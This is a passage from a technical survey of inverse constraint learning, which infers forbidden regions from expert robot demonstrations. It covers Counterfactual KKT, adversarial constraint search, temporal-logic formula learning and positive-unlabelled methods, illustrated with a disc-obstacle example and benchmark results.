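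The argument from better trajectories only shows that at least one state on the unconstrained path is forbidden, but Baert and colleagues label every unfamiliar state on that path as forbidden. In the disc example, the unconstrained policy drives along $y=0$. If the autoencoder flags every state at least 0.6 units from the expert's route, it flags the whole stretch from $x=3$ to $x=7$, but the disc only extends from $x=4$ to $x=6$. Half of the negative examples would then be on permitted floor, which is one reason some methods treat such states as unlabelled instead. Baert and colleagues train their unconstrained policy only once, whereas iterated-game methods keep retraining the policy against the latest version of the constraint.

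### Counterfactual KKT

The methods so far need a simulator or some other model of how the robot moves. Zhang and colleagues learn this model from the safe demonstrations and don't assume a shape for the forbidden region. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), trains a neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ that should be positive when the robot does something forbidden.

First, another network $\hat f$ learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The program then takes a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and generates 64 variations of it by adding random noise to the expert's actions. It uses $\hat f$ to simulate where each variation would lead, starting from the same state as the expert, and simulates the expert's own actions in the same way. Each simulated run gets the score

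$$\hat J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^H\hat V(s_H),$$

where $H$ is 24 and $\hat V$ estimates how much reward the robot can still earn from the state in which the run ends. The *advantage* of a variation is its score minus the score of the expert's actions. If it is positive, the program keeps the variation as a negative example.

Lemma 1 of the paper justifies this test. Suppose the expert is optimal, the dynamics are exact, and $\hat V$ is the true value of the best safe continuation (minus infinity if there is none). Then a variation with a positive advantage must violate the constraint at some step. If it didn't, the robot could follow the variation and then the best safe continuation, and get more reward than the expert without violating the constraint, which is impossible if the expert is optimal.

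The disc shows why the test needs $\hat V$ and how a poor estimate can produce a wrong label. Suppose the robot drives straight to $(3,0)$, which is permitted. The shortest safe route from there is another 7.36 units, for a total of 10.36. The expert needs only 10.20, so the advantage is correctly negative. But Zhang and colleagues train $\hat V$ only on states from demonstrations, and no demonstration passes through $(3,0)$. If $\hat V$ treats it like the expert's position at $(3,0.61)$, the estimated remaining distance is 7.14. The total then appears to be 10.14, less than the expert's, and the program labels a safe move as a violation.

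The network $\hat c$ learns from these negative examples through the loss

$$L_{\text{CF}}=\text{average over the kept variations of}\;\max\Big\{m-\frac1H\sum_{h}\hat c(s_h,a_h),\,0\Big\}^2 .$$

It pushes the mean value of $\hat c$ along each variation above a margin $m$, which is 1 for the simulated robots and 2 for the mazes. This requirement is stronger than Lemma 1 supports, since the lemma only guarantees a violation at one step. Zhang and colleagues justify using the mean by showing that most states on the kept variations are forbidden (75 to 100 per cent in their five robot tasks).

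A second loss uses the demonstrations themselves. It builds on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally has to satisfy. On the rim of the disc, the expert could shorten its path by moving inwards, and only the constraint prevents this. The conditions express this as a balance between the pull of the reward and the push of the constraint. Where the constraint isn't active, as on the straight parts of the path, its push must be zero. For a single step from $s$ to $s'$, Zhang and colleagues define

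$$\ell=-r(s,a)+\lambda\,\hat c(s,a)+\nu^{\top}\big(\hat f(s,a)-s'\big),$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ is the strength of the constraint's push and $\nu$ accounts for the robot's dynamics. The loss is the average over the experts' steps of

$$\lVert\nabla_{s,a}\,\ell\rVert^2+10\max\{\hat c,0\}^2+0.01\,(\lambda\hat c)^2+0.1\,|\hat c| .$$

The first term is zero when the forces balance. The second penalises $\hat c$ for marking an expert's step as forbidden, the third for a push away from the boundary, and the fourth for placing the expert too deep inside the safe region. This is an approximation, because the full conditions link all the steps of a run. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the full conditions, they got infinite or undefined losses on two tasks and much lower rewards on the others.

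Trained only on the negative examples, $\hat c$ ranked states well but marked every test state as forbidden. Trained with only the KKT loss, it usually marked too few states as forbidden. The share of test states it allowed was off by an average of 53 percentage points with the negative examples alone, 23 with the KKT loss alone, and 12 with both.

### How well CF-KKT recovers constraints

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT mainly with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed recordings but needs a second data set from worse policies, which may violate the constraint. They also adapted SMODICE, an imitation method, to mark states as safe or unsafe. In four two-dimensional mazes, CF-KKT had a mean IoU of 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, even though both had the additional data. CF-KKT did best in the maze with a disc-shaped obstacle, where its IoU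 was 0.815, compared with 0.428 for ICSDICE.

These figures show that CF-KKT puts the forbidden region in roughly the right place, but they don't show that it estimates the region's size correctly. For each method, Zhang and colleagues counted the 15 per cent of the map with the highest values of $\hat c$ as forbidden. If the true region covered 10 per cent of a map, even a perfect ranking would score only 0.67, and a method that greatly overestimated the region's size could score just as well.

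They also had a planner find routes to the goal through the cells that each method classified as safe. With CF-KKT, the robot spent between 4 and 9 per cent of its time in the forbidden region, depending on the maze, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE. Some of these violations came from the controller, which cut across corners even when the planner had the true map. The robot reached the goal about as often with CF-KKT as with ICSDICE. In the Wide maze, it succeeded from an average of 17.7 out of 20 starting points with CF-KKT and 18.3 with ICSDICE. In Zigzag, the averages were 18.7 and 17.3.

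The harder tests used five simulated walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which a policy trained with the learned constraint violated the true constraint.

| Task | Forbidden | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
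| BlockedHopper | foot joint bent by more than 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker_ls | forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on all five tasks, though results varied a lot between the ten training runs. On HalfCheetah, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. None of the policies satisfies a hard constraint. The constraint network learned only from safe data, but the policies in this test also learned from the worse data set, whichever method supplied the constraint. A developer who wanted to avoid unsafe data altogether would need to train the policy another way.

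### When the expert is not optimal

All of these methods can go wrong if one of the argument's premises is false. If the expert is inefficient, a more efficient trajectory may be safe. Chou and colleagues allow for this with a margin $\delta$, but the learner then learns less about the constraint. If the expert on the disc may drive 1 per cent farther than necessary, only paths shorter than 10.10 can be assumed unsafe, and the ellipse shrinks from a height of 1.01 to 0.71. A learner that knows the disc's centre can then infer only that the radius is between 0.71 and 1.

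For demonstrations by people steering a car in a simulator, Chou and colleagues used probabilities instead of a strict cut-off. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90 per cent of the demonstration's, and the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily to zero as its cost rose to match the demonstration's. This keeps more of the evidence, but the error was the largest in any of their experiments. When the inferred violations contradict one another or the demonstrations, the 2019 method searches for a region that explains as many of them as possible.

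Zhang and colleagues also give an example of how an imperfect expert can distort the learned constraint. In a separate experiment, they supplied the form of the constraint and had the program estimate one missing number from a single demonstration per robot. It recovered the squared radius of an obstacle exactly for a simulated quadcopter, and a position limit of −3 as −2.98 for HalfCheetah. For BlockedAnt, which had the same limit in this experiment, it returned −2.05, which is too strict because it forbids allowed positions between −3 and −2.05. The demonstrations in that task satisfied the KKT conditions less well, which suggests that they were further from optimal. ICSDICE's estimate of −3.99 was off by about as much in the other direction and would let the robot go too far.

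Scobee and Sastry's method can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration violates, because the constraint would give that demonstration a probability of zero. They suggest allowing some violations in future work. Baert and colleagues' autoencoder can still learn a constraint that a few demonstrations violate, because rare states have little influence on what it learns to reconstruct.

### When the cost is unknown

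The second objection to the argument is that the robot had a different reward. A bonus at $(5,1)$ explains the detour just as well as the disc does. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why methods generally assume that the reward is known.

One can sometimes estimate both the cost and the constraint. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), Chou, Ozay and Berenson use the KKT conditions to look for parameters of both that make the demonstrations locally optimal. A locally optimal path only has to be better than similar paths, so the expert's route over the disc would qualify even if a much shorter route existed on the other side of a wall.

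Experts with different goals can help too. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated ten runs by an agent that prefers grass and ten by an agent that prefers rock, neither of which could enter water. The runs weren't labelled by agent, so their program alternated between sorting them into two groups, estimating each group's preferences and looking for constraints that both groups share. A preference for grass may explain why the first agent avoids a patch of water, but not why the second one does. The program found the water on a 6-by-6 grid, but it also marked several ordinary cells as forbidden because neither agent's preferences had led it there.

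Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT with a reward that a neural network had learned from examples. The average number of violating steps rose from 15.3 to 89.4 on BlockedAnt, which is more than with ICSDICE, and from 54.3 to 133.5 on HalfCheetah. A predicted reward can be close to the true reward even when its slope is far off, and the KKT loss depends on the slope. When they also trained the network to match the slope of the true reward, the averages fell to 67.0 and 51.1. But someone who doesn't know the reward doesn't know its slope either, so 89.4 and 133.5 are a better guide to what would happen in practice.

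### When the model of the robot is wrong

The second premise fails if the robot could not have followed the better trajectory. Suppose a car has a wide turning circle, but the learner's model lets it turn on the spot. The car's wide curves then look like detours, and the learner infers obstacles that aren't there to explain them.

This is a particular concern for CF-KKT, which learns its model from demonstrations and then uses it to simulate actions that no expert took. For constraints of a known form, Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change in the model's weights changes the learned constraint by at most a roughly proportional amount. The result requires several regularity conditions and doesn't apply to constraints represented by a neural network.

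In each of the five robot tasks, at least 92 per cent of the kept variations violated the true constraint, so the learned model and value estimate were good enough to produce mostly real negative examples. How much the advantage test contributed is less clear. The noise in these tasks had a standard deviation of 2, while actions could only range from −1 to 1. If the expert's action is 0, the noise pushes it to one of the limits 62 per cent of the time. Actions this extreme may often break a limit on joint speed whether or not they bring more reward, and on BlockedAnt every kept variation violated the constraint at the first step. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected variations contained violations, which would settle the question.

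Even with a perfect model, the learned constraint may not carry over to another robot. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so a careful driver never gets into that state. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that inverse constraint learning recovers a constraint that also rules out states like this one, and which states those are depends on the car's dynamics. The same constraint would be too strict for a car with better brakes and not strict enough for one with worse brakes.

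## Generating negative examples by adversarial search

The unconstrained policy goes straight through the disc, which shows that something on that line is forbidden but not how far the forbidden region extends. A robot that already avoids the centre but otherwise takes the shortest path passes closer to the edge, so its path is a more informative negative example.

Adversarial search produces such runs in a loop. The learner trains a policy to maximise the task reward under the current guess at the constraint. It then changes the guess to forbid what the policy does but the expert doesn't, and retrains the policy.

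### Two rounds on the disc

Suppose the learner knows that the forbidden region is a disc centred at $(5,0)$ but not its radius. It starts with a radius of 0, so in the first round the policy drives 10 units straight through the centre. The expert stays at least 1 unit from the centre, so any radius above 0 and up to 1 forbids the policy's path and allows the expert's. A cautious learner picks the midpoint, 0.5.

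In the second round, the policy drives around the edge of this smaller disc. Its path is 10.05 units long, still shorter than the expert's 10.20, so it is another negative example by the argument from better trajectories. The policy passes 0.5 units from the centre and the expert passes 1 unit away, so the learner moves the radius to 0.75.

| Round | Forbidden radius | Length of the policy's path | How far the path enters the true disc | Next radius |
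|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10.05 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 10.11 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The error halves in each round, and after ten rounds the radius is 0.999. The radius never reaches 1, which matters for a hard constraint. A policy trained with the final radius follows the edge of the learned disc, so it enters the real disc by a thousandth of a unit in every run. The share of runs with a violation is therefore 100 per cent, however small the error is.

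A more aggressive learner would choose the constraint that penalises the policy most. If each step inside the disc incurs a penalty of 1, this constraint is the largest disc the expert never enters, and the learner finds the true radius after one round. This shortcut is safe only because the centre is known.

### The loop as a game

Scobee and Sastry's method adds one constraint at a time, but it needs a grid and a complete model of how the agent moves on it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to continuous movements by replacing the list of forbidden cells with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that should be close to 1 for permitted steps and close to 0 for forbidden ones. Training raises $\zeta$ along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along the current policy's. For steps that both take equally often, the two changes cancel.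 An extra term pulls $\zeta$ towards 1 everywhere, so the network forbids as little as possible.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which were not allowed to go below $x=-3$. The resulting policies did about as well as the experts. Anwar and colleagues then reused the constraint learned from Ant for an Ant with two disabled legs and for a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward, and the policies again reached the experts' level. Policies trained with constraints from two comparison methods never violated the constraint either, but they got less reward than an agent that ignored it, even though a violation ends the run. Those methods had evidently forbidden too much, which counting violations alone would not have revealed.

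Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the loop as a min-max problem:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,\;r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\;r-\lambda c)\Big].$$

Here $J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ over a run of the policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $\lambda$ is the weight on violations. The learner picks $c$ from a class of candidate constraints that the user fixes in advance. Each round has two steps:

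1. **Policy step.** With $c$ fixed, reinforcement learning trains $\pi$ to maximise $r-\lambda c$. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy violates $c$ more than the expert does, and falls (but not below 0) when it violates $c$ less.
2. **Constraint step.** The learner looks for the $c$ that maximises the average of $J(\pi_j,c)-J(\pi_E,c)$ over all the policies $\pi_j$ trained so far, minus a regularisation term.

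The average includes the earlier policies because, if the learner fitted the constraint only to the latest policy, it could drop the ban on the straight line as soon as the policy stopped driving there, and the policy would return to that line.

The policy only has to keep its expected total of $c$ at or below the expert's. If $c$ is never negative and the expert's total is 0, as with the disc, this is equivalent to the hard constraint, which applies at every step. Otherwise it is a soft constraint.

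Kim and colleagues prove that the search finds at least one constraint under which a trained policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and exceeds the expert's expected total violation of the *true* constraint by at most $\bar\epsilon T$. Here $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average regret, the extra penalty per step that the learner would have collected by using the single best constraint from the start. For example, if $T=1{,}000$, $\bar\epsilon=0.001$ and each forbidden step counts as a violation of 1, the policy takes on average at most one more forbidden step per run than the expert.

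The proof assumes that the true constraint belongs to the constraint class and that the policy step finds the best policy. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned constraint equals the true one, and Kim and colleagues consider such a guarantee too much to expect.

The loop did find the true constraint when the class of constraints was simple enough. Kim and colleagues gave an Ant robot either a speed limit of 0.75 or a slanted line that it must not cross, and restricted the learner to linear constraints. They also tested a one-shot method, which collects better trajectories once and fits the constraint once.

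| Distance from the true constraint | Slanted line | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| One-shot method | 0.311 | 0.246 |

The one-shot method adapts the 2018 method by Chou and colleagues. Evenly sampling trajectories of 1,000 steps is impractical, so Kim and colleagues searched with reinforcement learning. They also replaced the integer program with a regression. The table is therefore more a comparison of one round of data with ten rounds than a test of the original method. For the speed limit, the first round of the loop was no better than the one-shot method, so all of the gain came from later rounds.

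### Forbidding whatever the expert did not do

Suppose the learner wrongly believes that the forbidden disc is centred at $(5,-3)$. The largest such disc that the expert never enters has a radius of 3.94. It blocks the straight line, and the shortest way around it is 10.18 units long and at most 0.06 units below the expert's route. The loop then stops, because the policy behaves almost exactly like the expert and no larger disc is available. But the learned constraint forbids more than 45 square units of ordinary floor.

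The result is even worse if the class contains every possible constraint. The policy then can't spend more time in any place than the expert does, because some constraint would penalise exactly that place. Since all runs have the same number of steps, the policy must spend exactly as much time in each place as the expert. Kim and colleagues describe another way to reach the same outcome. Training often rewards a policy for some randomness, so it occasionally visits every state it can reach, and the learner gains by forbidding each one the expert didn't visit. Such a constraint does no harm while the robot repeats the same task, but it may make a new task impossible.

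Demonstrations of other tasks can rule out the false disc. An expert that drives from $(0,-3)$ to $(10,-3)$ passes through its centre, $(5,-3)$. If both experts obey the same constraint, that constraint cannot be a disc around this point. In the multi-task version of the game, the learner trains one policy per task and looks for a single constraint that all the experts satisfy and the policies violate.

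Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze with ten goals. A constraint learned from one goal contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then taking their average or maximum didn't work either. The maximum, for instance, keeps every false wall in any of the ten. When the learner used data from all ten goals together, its policies matched the experts after one round, and further rounds recovered most of the walls.

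Identifying a constraint everywhere takes a great many tasks. Kim and colleagues' condition for exact recovery requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must reduce the reward each expert can earn. A grid with 100 cells and four actions would need 400 such policies. Far fewer are enough if the learned policy only has to be about as safe as the experts on average over new tasks of the same kind. The number required then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, though halving the permitted error quadruples it.

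*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) reuses the multi-task game to learn control barrier functions, which a controller can use to keep a robot within safe states. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, address excessive caution differently. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, gives each action a value that combines expected reward with an estimate of safety. This balances caution against pursuing high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps.

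### ILCL: a genetic search for formulas

Cho and colleagues keep the game but have the constraint step return a temporal-logic formula, since a neural network that separates the expert from the policy doesn't explain the constraint to a person. Their method, ILCL, stores each formula as a tree, with operators such as "always" and "until" at the branches and comparisons such as "distance to red is above 0.2" at the leaves.

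A genetic algorithm improves a population of these trees by swapping branches between them and inserting, replacing or deleting parts. For each tree, a second search sets the numbers in the comparisons. A formula's score is the share of the policies' stored runs that violate it, minus a penalty for its size. If any demonstration violates the formula, the share counts as zero, so a single careless demonstration is enough to exclude the true constraint.

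The policy step then trains a policy to maximise reward while satisfying the best formula. It may not be clear until the end of a run whether the run satisfies "avoid blue until you reach green", which makes it hard to tell which action caused a violation. ILCL therefore tracks progress through the formula as part of the state and spreads the cost of a violation evenly over all the run's steps. Only runs that satisfy the current formula go into the store, so the next formula has to forbid something that the current one allows.

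Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | True constraint | Demonstrations | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | larger area, different regions |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | larger area, different regions |
| Wiping | press on the surface between two points and don't touch it elsewhere | 100 | wavy surface |
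| Peg in a shallow hole | keep the peg in contact with the hole once it is tilted, and with the gripper's jaw until it is in | 100 | hole tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10 |

Three of the five baselines learn constraints. These are Anwar and colleagues' method, Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, and TCL, which splits up the reward. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, imitate behaviour that has several stages. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. In the changed environments, the baselines violated the constraint in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. The comparison somewhat favours ILCL, because the three constraint-learning baselines evaluate single steps and cannot represent an order of events.

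ILCL itself violated the constraint in 63.3 per cent of runs with the tilted holes. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the measure, which counts a run as a violation if even one step breaks the constraint, and partly to the policy step, which treats the formula as a soft constraint. To judge the formulas separately, they took one learned formula per task and looked only at runs that satisfied it. Of these runs, 1.3, 18.5, 0 and 11.2 per cent violated the true constraint, in the order of the table. The formulas therefore captured the true constraint much better than the policies trained on them obeyed it.

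Small errors in the learned numbers may account for some of the remaining violations. In the second navigation task, the agent has to come within 0.06 of the red region, but the learned formula only requires it to come within 0.061. An agent that stops at that distance will fail the true condition, just as the robot with a learned radius of 0.999 always clips the disc.

Cho and colleagues also transferred the peg constraint to a real Franka Panda arm, with holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. They learned the formula in simulation and then trained a new policy on the real arm for each hole, which took four hours and up to 10,000 steps. The arm inserted the peg and kept it in contact with the hole in all three cases. The demonstration did not include success rates, so it shows that the formula can be useful on a real robot but not how reliably the arm succeeds.

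### A formula trained against an imitator

The game can also run without a task reward. In the imitation method by Liu and colleagues, the formula must describe both the task and the constraint, and the policy is trained only to satisfy the formula. *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version in detail. One network learns a formula in signal temporal logic, which can attach time windows to "always" and "eventually". Its score is a smooth approximation of robustness that always has the same sign as the exact value. A trajectory that briefly touches an obstacle therefore cannot receive a passing score, as it could with TLNet's averages.

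The second network, the policy, has a memory of past states and is trained to increase the robustness of its runs under the current formula. The program labels these runs as negative, adds them to the data and fits the formula again. It stops when no formula can separate the policy's runs from the expert's. If there are no negative examples at the start, a policy with random weights generates the first ones.

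In the first test, a wheeled robot had to visit region A or B, then go to region C, and always avoid an obstacle. The data consisted of 300 demonstrations. After four rounds, the method returned

$$\big(F_{[2,14]}\,d_A<1.5\;\vee\;F_{[4,12]}\,d_B<0.86\big)\;\wedge\;F_{[12,20]}\,d_C<0.69,$$

where $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ are the distances to the centres of the regions and the brackets give the permitted time steps. The obstacle is missing, although its distance was among the inputs. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could already classify the data without it, and that their method prefers simple formulas.

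This is the same failure as TLNet's on the block-pushing arm, and using an adversary did not prevent it. This is probably because the adversary's only objective was to satisfy the formula, and hitting the obstacle did not help with that. A policy rewarded for shorter paths would cut through an obstacle in its way.

The loop was more useful in the second test, where a car must infer from the behaviour of a vehicle beside it whether a pedestrian is crossing the road. The 800 initial trajectories already included negative examples, such as driving on when there was a pedestrian. After the first round, the policy drove too fast and stopped far in front of the other vehicle, a mistake absent from the original data. After three rounds, the formula included a limit on the car's speed in the middle of the run, and the mistake disappeared. Liu and colleagues also added a general speed limit by hand.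 A user who noticed that the obstacle was missing in the first test could add it by hand too.

### Rejecting a formula with a cheaper trajectory

The 2020 method by Chou and colleagues, which learned the rules for fetching coffee, also alternates between proposing a formula and looking for its weaknesses, but it uses a path planner instead of training a policy. It works as follows:

1. Propose a formula of the current length that all demonstrations satisfy and all stored counterexamples violate. The demonstrations must also be locally optimal under the formula.
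2. For each demonstration, look for a trajectory that satisfies the formula and the known requirements but costs less than the demonstration, allowing for the expert's inefficiency.
3. If there is one, reject the formula, store the trajectory as a counterexample and propose another formula. If no formula of this length is left, allow a longer one.
4. If no demonstration has a cheaper alternative, return the formula.

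In the disc example, the first proposal might be "eventually at $(10,0)$". The straight line satisfies it and is shorter than the expert's path, so the program rejects the formula. Adding "never in the disc" leaves no path shorter than the expert's, so the program accepts the new formula. The alternative formula "eventually at $(5,1)$ and eventually at $(10,0)$" is harder to reject, because the shortest path that satisfies it is less than 0.03 per cent shorter than the expert's. If the expert's path is allowed to be even that much longer than necessary, the shorter path is no longer a counterexample.

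The program needed three proposed formulas for the robot arm that fills and delivers a cup. The first let the arm visit the tap's button and the cup in either order, and restricted the gripper's angle only once the arm reached the customer. In the counterexamples, the arm saved effort by going to the cup first or by tilting the gripper. The second formula restricted the angle from the moment the arm grasped the cup, but still allowed either order. One of the two demonstrations was optimal under this formula, so it gave no counterexample, but the other did, and the third formula was correct. The errors the method can detect therefore depend on the starting positions in the demonstrations.

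Chou and colleagues prove that the method returns the shortest formula under which the demonstrations are optimal, if such a formula exists. The proof assumes that the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory when there is one. Their planner first solves a simplified version of the problem and then adjusts the solution to the robot's real dynamics. This can fail, and the method may then accept a formula that allows too much. If the cost function is also unknown, the search may never end, because there can be infinitely many cost functions to try.

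*Mining Causal Signal Temporal Logic Formulas for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Partovi Aria and Xu, 2025) combines counterexamples with policy training. Its framework refines a formula about causes in the environment together with the policy that uses it.

### Convergence and computing cost

Kim and colleagues' bound on violations shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, if the constraint step uses a suitable algorithm. In practice there are few rounds, and neither step finds the exact optimum. Cho and colleagues report that limited rounds and the instability of adversarial training often leave ILCL with a suboptimal constraint. They therefore compare the policies from all rounds with the expert's actions and return the formula whose policy comes closest, rather than the last formula.

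Another reason the last formula may not be the best is that a policy's runs still count as negative once it behaves like the expert. The next search then looks for a formula that rejects good behaviour. Liu and colleagues' stopping rule avoids this, provided the program can detect when the policy's runs have become indistinguishable from the expert's.

Kim and colleagues found that the policy step can also fail early in training, when the constraint is still meaningless and may set a limit too strict for the policy to learn anything. They start with a looser limit and tighten it during training. They also start each policy as an imitation of the expert, which reduces the training needed.

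Most of the computation goes into training a policy in every round. Kim and colleagues' settings amount to 20 rounds of 200,000 simulated steps for the speed limit, or 4 million steps in total, and 10 rounds of a million steps for the slanted line. Training a policy once with the known constraint took 1 million and 2 million steps respectively, so learning the constraint took four to five times as many steps. A single consumer graphics card was still enough for all their experiments. The multi-task version needs a policy for every task, which would have meant training ten per round in the maze, but Kim and colleagues used a route planner with ready-made controllers there instead.

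Anwar and colleagues reduce the computation by updating the constraint network up to ten times before retraining the policy. For these updates, they reuse the old policy's runs and reweight each step by the ratio of the new $\zeta$ to the old. If $\zeta$ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 for a step, that step counts a quarter as much, because a policy trained under the new constraint would rarely take it. The reweighting becomes unreliable when the constraint changes a lot, so they stop updating the network once the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies is too large. On HalfCheetah, the method needed both the reweighting and the early stopping to work well.

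Without policy training, computing time depends on the search for formulas. Each of the three proposals for the robot arm took Chou and colleagues 30 minutes on a desktop processor. For the quadrotor, they recovered the formula and the cost function in one 44-minute step, without the loop. Liu and colleagues needed only three or four rounds, but they warn that their search for a formula becomes computationally demanding with larger networks.

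### Violations that the search cannot find

A policy that maximises reward breaks a constraint only if doing so increases its reward. The loop therefore misses idle constraints such as the second forbidden disc, at $(5,6)$. More rounds don't help, because each new constraint only makes the policy take the next-best route, and the loop ends when that route is no better than the expert's.

This gap may not matter much for training. Kim and colleagues point out that a policy that only ever needs to visit certain states can be safe even if the constraint is unknown elsewhere. But an explanation of the expert's behaviour would still leave out the second disc, and a robot with a new task may drive through it.

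The search also depends on what its simulator includes. Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer bridge. The simulator contains no lion, so the policy takes the shorter bridge, and the learner infers that this bridge is forbidden. The search can therefore produce a negative example without simulating the danger, but if the simulator left out the shorter bridge, no policy could cross it and there would be no negative example.

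For the same reason, a simulator can be too realistic. Kim and colleagues altered their maze so that the robot could walk through the walls. If the walls had been solid, no policy could have passed through them, and the learner would have had no violations to learn from.

A constraint may also concern something the simulator doesn't record. Suppose an expert carries a paper cup and takes care not to squeeze it, but the state contains only the positions of the gripper and the cup. A policy that crushes the cup then produces the same data as the expert. The learner can't tell the two apart, so the loop ends as if it had succeeded.

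## Errors and ambiguity in generated negative examples

When a program labels a generated trajectory as a violation, it infers the violation rather than observing it, usually because the trajectory earns more reward than the expert's or goes where the expert never went. That inference can be wrong. The trajectory may be safe but unusual, like the mirror-image route under the disc. It may violate the constraint at only a few steps, while the program labels every step as a violation. Or it may not have violated the constraint yet, even though the robot can no longer avoid doing so.

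Errors in generated negative examples are hard to measure outside a test. Zhang and colleagues could check their examples only because they had set the constraint themselves.

### Safe but unusual

Some methods treat unfamiliar states or actions as unsafe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes several earlier ones. One draws a region around the experts' states and labels points just outside it as unsafe. Another labels the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. A third trains a model to imitate the expert and labels as unsafe any action the model would rarely take. In the disc example, the first method would forbid a strip above the expert's route as well as one below it, though the floor above is free. The third would forbid stopping in the middle of an empty room.

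Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid such labels by treating the safety of undemonstrated states as uncertain. Their algorithm keeps the value of actions in those states lower, on average, than the value of demonstrated actions, so the agent prefers demonstrated states but can still learn how to return to them.

A more general approach, *positive-unlabelled learning*, trains a classifier from examples known to be positive and an unlabelled mix of positive and negative examples. Peng and Billard (2024) applied it to constraints in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*. The experts' states are the positive examples because they are known to be safe. The states from generated high-reward runs are unlabelled because such a run typically passes through safe states on its way to a forbidden one.

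The method first trains an ordinary classifier to tell demonstrated states from generated ones. It then corrects for the fact that many generated states are safe. Let $f$ be the share of all safe states in the data that come from demonstrations. If this share is the same everywhere in the safe region, then

$$P(\text{demonstrated}\mid s)=f\cdot P(\text{safe}\mid s),$$

so a state is more likely safe than not when the classifier's output is above $0.5f$, not $0.5$.

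Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrated states and 1,000 generated states, and 600 of the generated states are safe. Then $f=1000/1600=0.625$ and the threshold is about 0.31. A patch of permitted floor that contains 40 demonstrated and 60 generated states gets an output of 0.4. An ordinary classifier would forbid it, but the corrected one allows it.

Requiring $f$ to be the same everywhere is a strong condition, because the expert and the generated runs must then be distributed over the floor in the same way within the permitted region. The disc example does not meet this condition. The straight line to the disc passes through $(3,0)$, which is permitted, but the expert is already at a height of 0.61 by that point. At $(3,0)$ the classifier is trained only on generated states, so its output there is close to 0, and no sensible threshold corrects the error.

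Peng and Billard discard generated runs that earn too little reward compared with the demonstration from the same starting point, because a badly trained policy may visit states that are safe but useless for the task. They also store the states that each round most confidently marks as forbidden and train on them again in later rounds, so that the network keeps marking them as forbidden after the policy learns to avoid them. Averaging over earlier policies serves the same purpose in Kim and colleagues' loop.

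They tested the method in three simulated environments, with five training runs each:

- **Point-Circle:** a robot earns reward for following a circle of radius 10 but must stay between walls at $x=\pm6$ (20 demonstrations).
- **Point-Obstacle:** a robot must reach a target behind an obstacle made of a rectangle and a circle (6 demonstrations).
- **Ant-Wall:** a four-legged robot must not go below $x=-3$ (45 demonstrations).

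In the first two environments, the constraint the method learned overlapped more with the true constraint and led to fewer violations than the one learned by Anwar and colleagues' method. In Ant-Wall there was little difference. Peng and Billard published these results only as curves. Without the memory, the overlap in Point-Obstacle kept oscillating after about two million training steps. Peng and Billard tuned the threshold by hand, to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, instead of estimating $f$ from the data.

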